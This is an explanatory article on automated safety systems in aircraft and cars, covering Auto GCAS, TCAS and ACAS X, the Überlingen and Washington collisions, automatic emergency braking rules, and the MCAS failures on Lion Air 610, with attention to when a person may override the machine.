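The computer changes nothing while the pilot's command satisfies the rule. High above the ground, the last term is large, so almost any command does. In a dive, *b* shrinks and *b*′ is negative, until the pilot's command would break the rule. The computer then chooses the pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls) that satisfies the rule with the smallest change to the pilot's command.

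The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how late the correction starts. Setting *k*₁ = *k*₂²/4 brings the aircraft to the buffer without bobbing up and down, but such a smooth correction can be a nuisance if it starts earlier than necessary. In the example dive, fixed constants that never require more than 5 g would start a gentle correction roughly 300 m above the buffer, although a full pull-up could wait until 210 m. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore searched in advance for constants that produce a late, hard and continuous pull at many combinations of bank, pitch and speed, so that the computer only has to look them up in flight.

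A second set of barrier functions keeps the pull-up from stalling the wings or exceeding load limits. This layer can weaken a recovery command, and the recovery layer cannot overrule it, so the software prioritizes doing no harm over preventing the collision.

To test the method, Altunkaya and Özkol simulated 850 dives by an F-16 over flat ground. Each dive started from random conditions, with the aircraft 1,000 to 5,000 m up, flying at 200 to 350 m/s, and its nose 10 to 75 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft avoided the ground in 849 of the dives. Its lowest altitude averaged 100 m, the same as the buffer.

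In the one failure, the simulated aircraft started at 1,121 m with its nose 65 degrees down and its wings banked at 97 degrees, moving at 330 m/s, about the speed of sound. It pulled 9 g and still hit the ground. If it was moving in the direction its nose pointed, an immediate wings-level pull-up at 9 g would have lost about 770 m, leaving little more than a second to roll upright and build up to 9 g. A barrier function can keep an aircraft safe only if some permitted command satisfies the rule, and from that starting point probably none did.

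Altunkaya and Özkol also report that the method caused no nuisance activations, but the simulations are weaker evidence for this. All 850 runs began in a dive, so none tested whether the system stays inactive during ordinary low flying. The researchers compared the shape of each pull-up command with an ideal one, using a measure that ignores the command's timing and size. The average minimum altitude is better evidence of good timing, though early and late recoveries can cancel out in an average. The researchers also acknowledge that performance over real terrain needs more work, as they used only flat ground and smooth artificial hills.

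### Overriding it, and when it holds back

Auto GCAS works without any action from the pilot and has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin. In the 30-degree dive, a pilot who cancels a correct recovery the moment it starts at 310 m has 0.8 seconds to start a 5 g pull-up before the 100 m buffer is used up and the aircraft can no longer avoid the ground. Even an instant 9 g pull-up could wait only about 1.6 seconds. A pilot who is surprised by the recovery therefore has no time to investigate it, so the override is useful to a pilot who already knows why the recovery is wrong, for example because the stored terrain is inaccurate and the real ground is in plain view.

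Altunkaya and Özkol list the pilot's ability to intervene among the conditions for doing no harm. Yet when they simulated a pilot who kept commanding a dive through the buffer, the system pulled up, returned control once the aircraft was clear, and stepped in again when the pilot's commands threatened the buffer. The automatic pitch commands switched rapidly on and off. Overriding the pilot is sensible if the pilot is disoriented and pushing the wrong way, but it would be a serious fault if the map were wrong, and nothing in the rule distinguishes the two cases.

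The system also has inhibits, which are conditions that stop it from commanding a recovery. The open-source version first checks itself for errors and does nothing if, for example, the attitude data is faulty. It also does nothing during landing, because every landing resembles an imminent collision with the ground. Engineers are supposed to find the other cases by systematically analyzing failures and normal operations. Each inhibit prevents some unwanted recoveries but leaves a gap in protection, so a pilot who becomes disoriented on the approach to a runway may get no help.

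### The record in service

Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, told a conference that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). This is the newest count, and Lockheed Martin's website gives the same figures. Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first save came within months of the system's introduction in 2014, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack.

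Before then, ground collisions were the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives to them between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). They account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Their share of F-16 losses is less certain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, puts it at 26%, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* puts it at roughly half.

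Twelve saves in twelve years is one a year, well below the old crash rate, but this doesn't mean the system misses most crashes. The old rate covers the whole F-16 fleet, and by 2022 only about two thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system. The amount and type of flying may also have changed. By contrast, the system has done better than forecast. Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service, and it has already passed that number. Either the forecast was too low, or people count saves more generously than they count likely crashes.

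Saves are harder to count than crashes because somebody has to judge what the pilot would have done without the system. The Air Force Safety Center credits Auto GCAS with three F-22 saves. Lockheed Martin, following a separate Defense Department analysis, accepts only one, a 2020 case in Alaska in which a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft past 90 degrees. The disputed cases are the 2016 warning over the Gulf of Mexico, after which the pilot flew the recovery, and the 2021 recovery over the Pacific. The F-22's fixed altitude floor makes the judgement harder, because crossing a chosen altitude is weaker evidence of an imminent crash than having only one escape path left above the terrain.

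The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 had no such accident in more than eight years after the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. In April 2018, however, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team flew into the ground in Nevada, killing its pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the pilot had passed out at over 8 g during a descending half-loop, after a period of inverted flight. The pilot was completely incapacitated for about five seconds and began moving the controls again about one second before impact. Auto GCAS is designed to prevent this kind of accident. The claim can therefore be true only of F-16s with the system installed and working, and the crash counts against Auto GCAS only if this aircraft had it.

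Auto GCAS itself failed before an F-16 crashed in South Korea in 2023. The jet partly lost electrical power eleven seconds after takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In under 30 seconds, several essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the pilot where the horizon is. The jet came down in a field (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Investigators could not find the original fault. The power failure took away both the instruments the pilot needed to keep track of the ground and the system meant to protect a pilot who loses track of it.

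In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Together with the saves, this is strong evidence that the system works when its sensors, power and map are working. The Air Force Research Laboratory puts the share of F-16 ground-collision deaths prevented at 98%, but this figure is harder to check because it depends on how many equipped aircraft would have crashed without the system.

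### Aircraft that cannot just pull up

A fighter has so much thrust for its weight that one escape manoeuvre is enough, but this is not true of other aircraft. The US Navy has tested a related system for the older F/A-18 Hornet. The pilot moves the Hornet's throttles by hand, so the system can steer the aircraft but cannot add power. It levels the wings and pulls up only after the pilot has missed both visual and audible warnings. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes 64 test flights, 16 of them specifically to find nuisance activations over desert and mountains. The testers found only minor anomalies, none of which required a design change. The Navy plans to introduce the system this year. It has conceded in budget documents that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's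 *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Another Aviation Week article reports that the Navy will also fit Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

Light aircraft and large transports climb poorly but can often turn tightly. If a light aircraft flying at 60 m/s towards a cliff that rises 200 m above it climbs at 4 m/s, it needs 50 seconds and 3 km to get over the top. It can turn away within about 640 m in a 30-degree bank. Over flat ground, a wings-level pull-up is better because turning does not move the aircraft away from the ground.

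The open-source system therefore calculates three escape paths: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It compares each with the terrain and marks a path as blocked when that path drops into the buffer. As long as one is clear, the system does nothing. When the last path becomes blocked, the system flies that one, which is still just flyable because of the buffer. Its developers call this rule "last man standing". If the last two paths become blocked at the same moment, the system chooses the straight climb if it is one of them, and otherwise the left turn.

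In a narrowing valley, for example, a ridge ahead might rule out the straight climb first. The system doesn't act yet, because the pilot can still turn either way. A few seconds later the valley wall blocks the left turn, and soon afterwards the path of the right turn also enters its buffer. The system then turns the aircraft right. If it had acted as soon as the climb was ruled out, it would have interrupted many pilots who were about to turn anyway.

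But because the system waits, the other two paths have already failed the test when the recovery starts, so if the wind estimate or the map is wrong along the last one, the aircraft has no alternative. A light aircraft also has less spare performance than a fighter to make up for the error, and its climb depends heavily on weight and air density, so the prediction has to be more accurate for the same buffer to be enough. A larger buffer would make the last path safer, but the system would then step in earlier, and in mountain valleys that could mean interrupting pilots on ordinary flights. Regulators would still need to decide how often such a system may fail before letting it take the controls.

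## Who prevails when the person and the machine disagree: aircraft advisories and automatic braking

Ground collision avoidance involves one moving object, but when two aircraft converge, both can move, and they may dodge in the same direction. TCAS II prevents this by giving the two crews opposite instructions, which each crew then has to fly. In 1989 the FAA issued a rule requiring collision avoidance equipment on large airliners, according to the NTSB's final report on the 2025 Washington collision. Three years earlier, an airliner and a light aircraft had collided at Cerritos, California, killing 82 people.

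### How TCAS issues an advisory

About once a second, TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies carry altitude, and the delay before each reply gives the distance. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a rough time to the closest approach, so two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds left. (Two aircraft drifting together at 10 knots would also have 30 seconds left when they were only 500 feet apart, so TCAS applies a minimum distance as well.)

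TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". The crew hears this second advisory up to about 35 seconds before the closest approach at cruising altitude, and about 15 seconds before it at the lowest altitudes where TCAS issues one.

The computer chooses an instruction by projecting both flight paths, assuming that the pilot will start to respond within 5 seconds. It compares a climb with a descent and favours the one that leaves more vertical distance, preferably without the aircraft crossing each other's altitude. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that still leaves enough room. TCAS never instructs a pilot to turn, and it measures bearing too imprecisely to determine the other aircraft's heading.

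TCAS also does not account for the pilots' intentions or the controller's clearances. Suppose an aircraft is 1,500 feet below another and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and its pilot plans to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The pilot will level off in 10 seconds, but TCAS predicts that the aircraft will reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds. It may issue a "Level off" advisory when the pilot is already about to level off, which is a nuisance activation.

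When both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate by radio. The first to select a direction sends the other a restriction. If it selects a climb, for example, the other unit must not select a path above the first aircraft. If both select the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

### Why one pilot's override endangers both aircraft

Suppose two airliners are level at the same altitude and receive advisories 25 seconds before their closest approach. A pilot who responds takes 5 seconds to begin and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. In the remaining 20 seconds, each aircraft can move 500 feet, ignoring the time it takes to build up vertical speed.

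| What the crews do | Vertical distance at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | 1,000 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | 500 feet |
| One follows, the other flies the opposite way | 0 feet |
| Neither manoeuvres | 0 feet |

Ignoring the advisory halves the separation, and flying against it removes all of it. The other crew can follow its own advisory and still end up in the collision. A fighter pilot who cancels a ground recovery mostly endangers that one aircraft, but a pilot who overrides an advisory also defeats the other crew's protection.

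On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and technicians had taken the visual conflict alert out of service for maintenance. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

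Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the crew was already descending and the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew, and the Boeing's crew reported its descent only about 13 seconds before the impact. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

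The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the two advisories would have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its advisory. Pilots needed a rule about which to follow when the two conflicted, but the international rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory.

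The International Civil Aviation Organization afterwards made it explicit that the advisory prevails. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, sets out the current rule. Pilots follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and they must never manoeuvre against it. The exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over the advisory.

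Giving the controller priority would also have been consistent, but it would have worked less well. A controller talks to one aircraft at a time and uses radar that updates every few seconds, while TCAS updates about every second and instructs both crews almost at once. TCAS also keeps working when the controller is busy or has missed the conflict, which is usually why the aircraft are so close.

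Engineers also changed the software so that version 7.1 checks whether the other aircraft is responding properly. If both are descending, it can reverse the advisory for the pilot who obeyed, from descend to climb. Version 7.1 also replaced an unclear instruction, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "Level off, level off". IATA and EUROCONTROL report that some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

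### How often pilots follow the advisory

*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes a EUROCONTROL study of whether pilots obey the rule. Aircraft transponders send details of each advisory to ground radars, and the researchers collected a year of these messages from the busiest part of European airspace. There were 1,373 resolution advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or one every 6,567 hours. At 700 flying hours a year, a pilot would receive one about every nine years.

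The researchers left out advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds and compared the aircraft's vertical speed at 8 seconds with the speed TCAS had called for.

| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

Eight seconds after an advisory is very early to judge whether a pilot is flying the wrong way, so the one-third figure may not indicate a serious problem with TCAS. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS calls for a descent. The standard allows 5 seconds before the response begins, and at the quarter of a g that TCAS assumes, the aircraft needs another 4 seconds to stop climbing. At 8 seconds it is still going up, even though the pilot has responded as the designers expect. The radar data can also be delayed by up to 3 seconds, and the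 tracking software on the ground estimates vertical speed imprecisely.

EUROCONTROL reanalysed the data in 2021 after receiving comments on the first report. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the updated study, includes a second method that is more lenient when the pilot has to make a large change in vertical speed. By this method, pilots had followed 55% of advisories at 8 seconds and flown the opposite way on 1%. EUROCONTROL did not decide which method was better and said that data from the aircraft themselves might be needed.

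The figure of one third is therefore weak evidence that pilots defy TCAS. A much safer conclusion is that they often respond too slowly or too gently, since the two methods give nearly the same results at 12 seconds, 55% and 54%. Compliance was worst for the advisories that required the most from pilots. According to FlightGlobal, it never exceeded 30% for "climb" and "descend" instructions under the original method, however long they lasted.

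The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. About two thirds of the advisories were "Level off" instructions, which often come when the controller has separated the aircraft correctly, so some pilots may have judged them unnecessary. That explanation is less convincing for the advisories that TCAS strengthened or reversed because the first one was not working. Pilots flew roughly half of these too weakly or in the wrong direction, although there were only about 30.

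The study also could not measure how much danger the poor responses caused. In 84% of encounters only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the usual risk was not that two crews would follow conflicting plans, as at Überlingen. Drozdowski and Michalski found cases in which a poor response left much less vertical distance between the aircraft, but too few for reliable statistics.

### Letting the autopilot comply

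One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested this along with a new traffic display and a training programme. Pilots fully complied in 68% of runs, though on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. This gap is another reason to check how a study defines compliance. The new display made no significant difference, but training helped.

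Automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. A plausible reason is that pilots took back control when they saw their aircraft heading towards the other one. If so, automation is least effective in manoeuvres that look wrong to pilots, and a pilot who interrupts a crossing climb halfway may stop climbing at the other aircraft's altitude.

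Airbus has put into service a system in which the autopilot, when engaged, flies the advisory while the pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. If the pilots are flying by hand, the system shows them the vertical speed to fly. IATA and EUROCONTROL credit the system with reducing overreactions, such as climbing too far, which may bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Airbus offers it as a response to the EUROCONTROL figures, together with a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

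### ACAS X: computing the advisory from costs

Engineers wrote the rules and thresholds for TCAS by hand, and correcting one rule risked disrupting another. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation in advance.

A situation, or state *s*, includes the vertical distance between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the advisory already showing. For each possible action *a*, including saying nothing, the model gives the probability *P* of every state that could follow a second later. It allows for the other aircraft changing course, and for a pilot who responds late. The computer then solves

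*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)],

where *c* is the immediate cost of the action and *J* is the lowest expected cost from that state onward. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time. This method is called dynamic programming. A near collision has a very high cost, an advisory has a small one, and reversing an advisory costs somewhat more. In flight, the system looks up the answer in the resulting table and averages over its uncertainty about where the aircraft are.

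An example with invented penalties, 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an advisory, shows why the system sometimes waits. Early in an encounter, an advisory would leave a near-collision risk of 0.1%, for a total expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. There is an 80% chance that the other aircraft is about to level off without one. If it does not, an advisory a second later leaves a risk of 0.2%. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.002) = 0.0024, so the system waits. Later in the encounter, an immediate advisory leaves a risk of 1%, an advisory a second later leaves a risk of 10%, and the chance that the problem will resolve itself is only 50%. The expected penalty is now 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for acting and 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.1) = 0.055 for waiting, so the system issues the advisory.

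This is the threshold rule for automatic action, except that the value of waiting now includes the chance to decide again a second later. The core of the method is optimisation over a model that engineers specify, although the NTSB describes the algorithms as based on machine learning. The results can only be as good as that model and the penalties it uses.

In simulations that the NTSB cites, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and issued 65% fewer alerts than TCAS. Its standard was finished in 2018, yet no airline was using the system when the NTSB completed its report in early 2026. European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS.

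### Washington: an advisory that TCAS was built to withhold

The crew of the airliner in the January 2025 Washington collision had no resolution advisory to follow or override, because TCAS II blocks these advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Their TCAS issued only a traffic advisory, about 19 seconds before the collision, when the airliner was some 450 feet above the ground and a nautical mile from the army helicopter.

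The inhibit exists to prevent nuisance activations. In the early days of TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS can filter out many of those alerts, but according to the NTSB, nobody ever adjusted the inhibit altitudes.

Without a resolution advisory, the crew had little guidance. Their airline, PSA, told pilots to look for the other aircraft after a traffic advisory but not to manoeuvre on that advisory alone. The captain was turning onto the final approach at the time, and both pilots were busy. Homendy testified that even a quick look in the right direction would probably not have been enough to spot the helicopter, because for 9 seconds after the alert its lights were hard to tell from the city lights behind it. The pilots pulled up about a second before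 the impact.

Many PSA pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know the altitude below which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories. A pilot who does not know this could easily take the absence of an instruction to mean that no manoeuvre was needed. The cockpit display shows "TA ONLY" when resolution advisories are inhibited, but a crew in the last minute of a circling approach at night has little time to think about what that implies.

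The air traffic tower had the opposite problem, too many alerts. According to the NTSB's final report, the conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Homendy cites an earlier study that estimated that 81 to 87% of such alerts are nuisances.

The NTSB simulated the encounter with newer equipment. With ACAS Xa, the airliner's crew would have received the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but still no resolution advisory, because ACAS Xa has the same inhibit altitudes as TCAS II. When the investigators allowed resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The airliner was slightly above 300 feet when it pulled up, so that limit would not have blocked an advisory. When the simulated helicopter had ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development,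 the risk fell by more than 50% with the airliner's equipment unchanged.

These results assume that pilots respond. The NTSB thought the airliner's crew probably would have responded, because PSA trained its pilots to obey resolution advisories promptly, even against a controller's instructions. The EUROCONTROL data are reason for a little less confidence, especially that a crew would follow a climb instruction during a landing.

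The simulations also cover only one encounter, which ended in a collision, so they do not show how many safe landings a lower inhibit altitude would disrupt. On the two helicopter routes near the airport, helicopters passed within 500 feet of airliners an average of 5.6 times a month. A climb advisory on final approach means abandoning the landing, which adds work for a busy tower and could bring the airliner close to other traffic. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to first evaluate lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa, then require them on existing aircraft if they prove safe. It also asked for ACAS X on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and for ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready.

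Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. On 7 December 2026, negotiators announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act, which requires aircraft to carry ADS-B In. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the bill also narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their positions. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives the deadline for ADS-B In as 2031.

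ADS-B In would have given the airliner's crew much more time. In the NTSB's simulation, the first spoken alert came 59 seconds before the collision and gave the helicopter's direction and distance. But ADS-B In on its own informs pilots without issuing resolution advisories, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter and decide what to do while flying the approach. Doing so is realistic with 59 seconds but much less realistic with 19.

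### When a car brakes for its driver

Automatic emergency braking has the opposite default. The car brakes unless the driver intervenes, and its designers have to decide how long it should wait before braking.

A car travelling at speed *v* that can decelerate at *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so full braking must begin at least that long before impact to prevent a crash with a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, with *a* at 9 m/s², that time is 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.2 at 80 km/h and 1.5 at 100 km/h. A driver can also swerve. Moving 1.8 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.85 seconds at any speed.

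Below about 55 km/h, an automatic braking system can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car in time, and few drivers will object to braking at that point. At 100 km/h, the system has to start braking about 0.7 seconds before the last moment to swerve, when some drivers will be about to change lanes. Requiring cars to avoid crashes at higher speeds therefore causes more nuisance activations, even with perfect sensors.

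UN Regulation 152, which applies to cars in Europe and many other countries, largely avoids this conflict. It requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to around 40 km/h, and only to slow down before impact at higher speeds. If the car can predict the collision early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking begins. Drivers must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency is enough, and the regulation's examples are pressing the accelerator to the floor and using the turn signal. Many manufacturers also treat a firm turn of the steering wheel as such an action.

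The 0.8 seconds give the driver a brief chance to veto the braking. A driver already pulling out to overtake cancels it by steering or accelerating, without having to think about the machine. A driver who is looking elsewhere has too little time to respond, but is also the most likely to need the brakes.

An override can still help after mistaken braking has begun. Suppose a car at 80 km/h brakes fully by mistake, and the car behind follows at a one-second gap, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If nobody intervenes, the second car hits the first at about 50 km/h. If the first driver cancels the braking after 1.5 seconds and holds the remaining speed, the cars miss each other by about 2 m, but if the driver cancels after 2 seconds, they still collide.

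Pressing the accelerator is also an ambiguous signal. A driver who panics and hits the wrong pedal gives the car the same input as one who has decided the braking is a mistake, and the override then removes protection that the panicked driver still needs.

### The American standard and the evidence on braking

The US standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in 2024 for almost all new light vehicles. Automatic braking must work at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h). In tests, the car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without any help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. To stop in time at those speeds, the car must start braking while the driver could still swerve.

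The standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking the driver applies. These tests can identify clearly unacceptable cars, but they don't cover the shadows, overpasses, and vehicles turning out of the way that cars will encounter millions of times on real roads.

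Drivers have reported false braking in large numbers. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, mostly in cars with driver assistance switched on. That month it also opened an investigation into Honda's emergency braking, which covered about three million cars by April 2024. Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, because most drivers never report a brief, harmless jolt, and some who do may have failed to notice a real hazard.

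The benefits are easier to measure. A January 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, found that cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, it was only 9%. The analysis compared cars on the road rather than running a controlled experiment, so some of the difference may come from who buys the equipped cars. It also counted only crashes in which the equipped car hit something, so the 49% does not account for the crashes that wrongful braking tends to cause, in which another vehicle hits the equipped car.

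On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the standard's deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces it as an extension. The agency says it proposed the delay because the technology has not improved as fast as it expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the danger it causes.

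Safety groups object to the delay, which Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026). Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group finds it odd that the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. A court challenge to the standard, filed in January 2025, has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

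The delay would be easier to judge if NHTSA had figures for false braking at high speed. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the harm from the delay is limited to the additional crashes that the stricter standard would prevent. That harm must be weighed against the harm from braking too early or for no reason, which nobody has measured well.

### Instructing a person or acting first

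Where people are slow or inattentive, a machine that acts first works better than one that only tells them what to do. In the EUROCONTROL study, even professional pilots, who must follow a strict rule and train regularly, often responded to advisories too slowly or too gently.

Yet pilots, who do the flying themselves, have less freedom to disagree than drivers do. A driver may cancel the braking for any reason, while a pilot may refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. The difference makes sense because a driver may know something the car doesn't, such as a plan to change lanes, while a pilot may know less than TCAS. A pilot who sees an aircraft through the window may be looking at the wrong one, as the international pilots' association warns, and cannot see which advisory TCAS has given the other crew. Refusing an advisory can also undermine the other crew's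 attempt to avoid a collision, because the two aircraft's manoeuvres are coordinated, whereas automatic braking involves no joint manoeuvre with the car behind.

This is also the best argument for automatic response in aircraft. It makes each crew's manoeuvre more predictable to the other and frees the pilots to watch for the rare case in which a stall or terrain warning should take priority. The weak point is the crossing climb, where pilots have to let the autopilot fly them through the other aircraft's altitude.

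## Protective systems that act on false sensor data

Between 2008 and 2019, three airliners pitched down because their computers received false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so automatic systems lower the nose to prevent a stall. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure the angle.

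Two of the aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and all 346 people aboard them died. The third was an Airbus A330, which landed with more than a hundred people injured. None of the three was about to stall, so the automatic action created the danger.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The FAA's return-to-service review (2020) explains that these engines make the control column lighter to pull near a stall and in hard manoeuvres than the rules allow. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

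The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS read the angle of attack from one vane, although the aircraft has two.
2. Above a threshold that depended on speed, it moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took about nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from wherever it then was.

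MCAS therefore limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total. On the 737's trim scale, 0 units is the nose-down end and one unit is about one degree. From a typical take-off setting of 5.6, two full movements would bring the stabiliser almost to the end of its travel. With a vane stuck on a high reading, the pilots' use of the trim switches reset MCAS, and even a brief press allowed another full movement.

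Boeing at first limited each MCAS movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Boeing raised the limit during development, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people aboard. A repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement left angle-of-attack vane, which read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. During takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The captain's displays also showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's.

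The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, gives a second-by-second account. MCAS first activated when the flaps finished retracting, and it ran for about 10 seconds. The crew then extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, until they retracted them a second time. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the flaps during that second retraction, so the pilots had probably not connected the flaps with the system's activation.

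Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain trimmed against it each time and mostly kept the stabiliser between 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the unreliable airspeed checklist, which had taken over a minute to find. The airspeed problem was real, but the steps that would have stopped the stabiliser were in a different checklist.

About a minute before the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, who responded to MCAS with much shorter presses of the switch. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when the sequence in the table began.

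| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 units |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units |
| 1 | Until the end | None | Not given |

The switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. Earlier in the flight, the captain had trimmed for eight seconds and raised it by 1.6 units, or 0.2 units per second. At that rate, a pilot needs to press the switches for more than 12 seconds to undo a full nine-second MCAS movement. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

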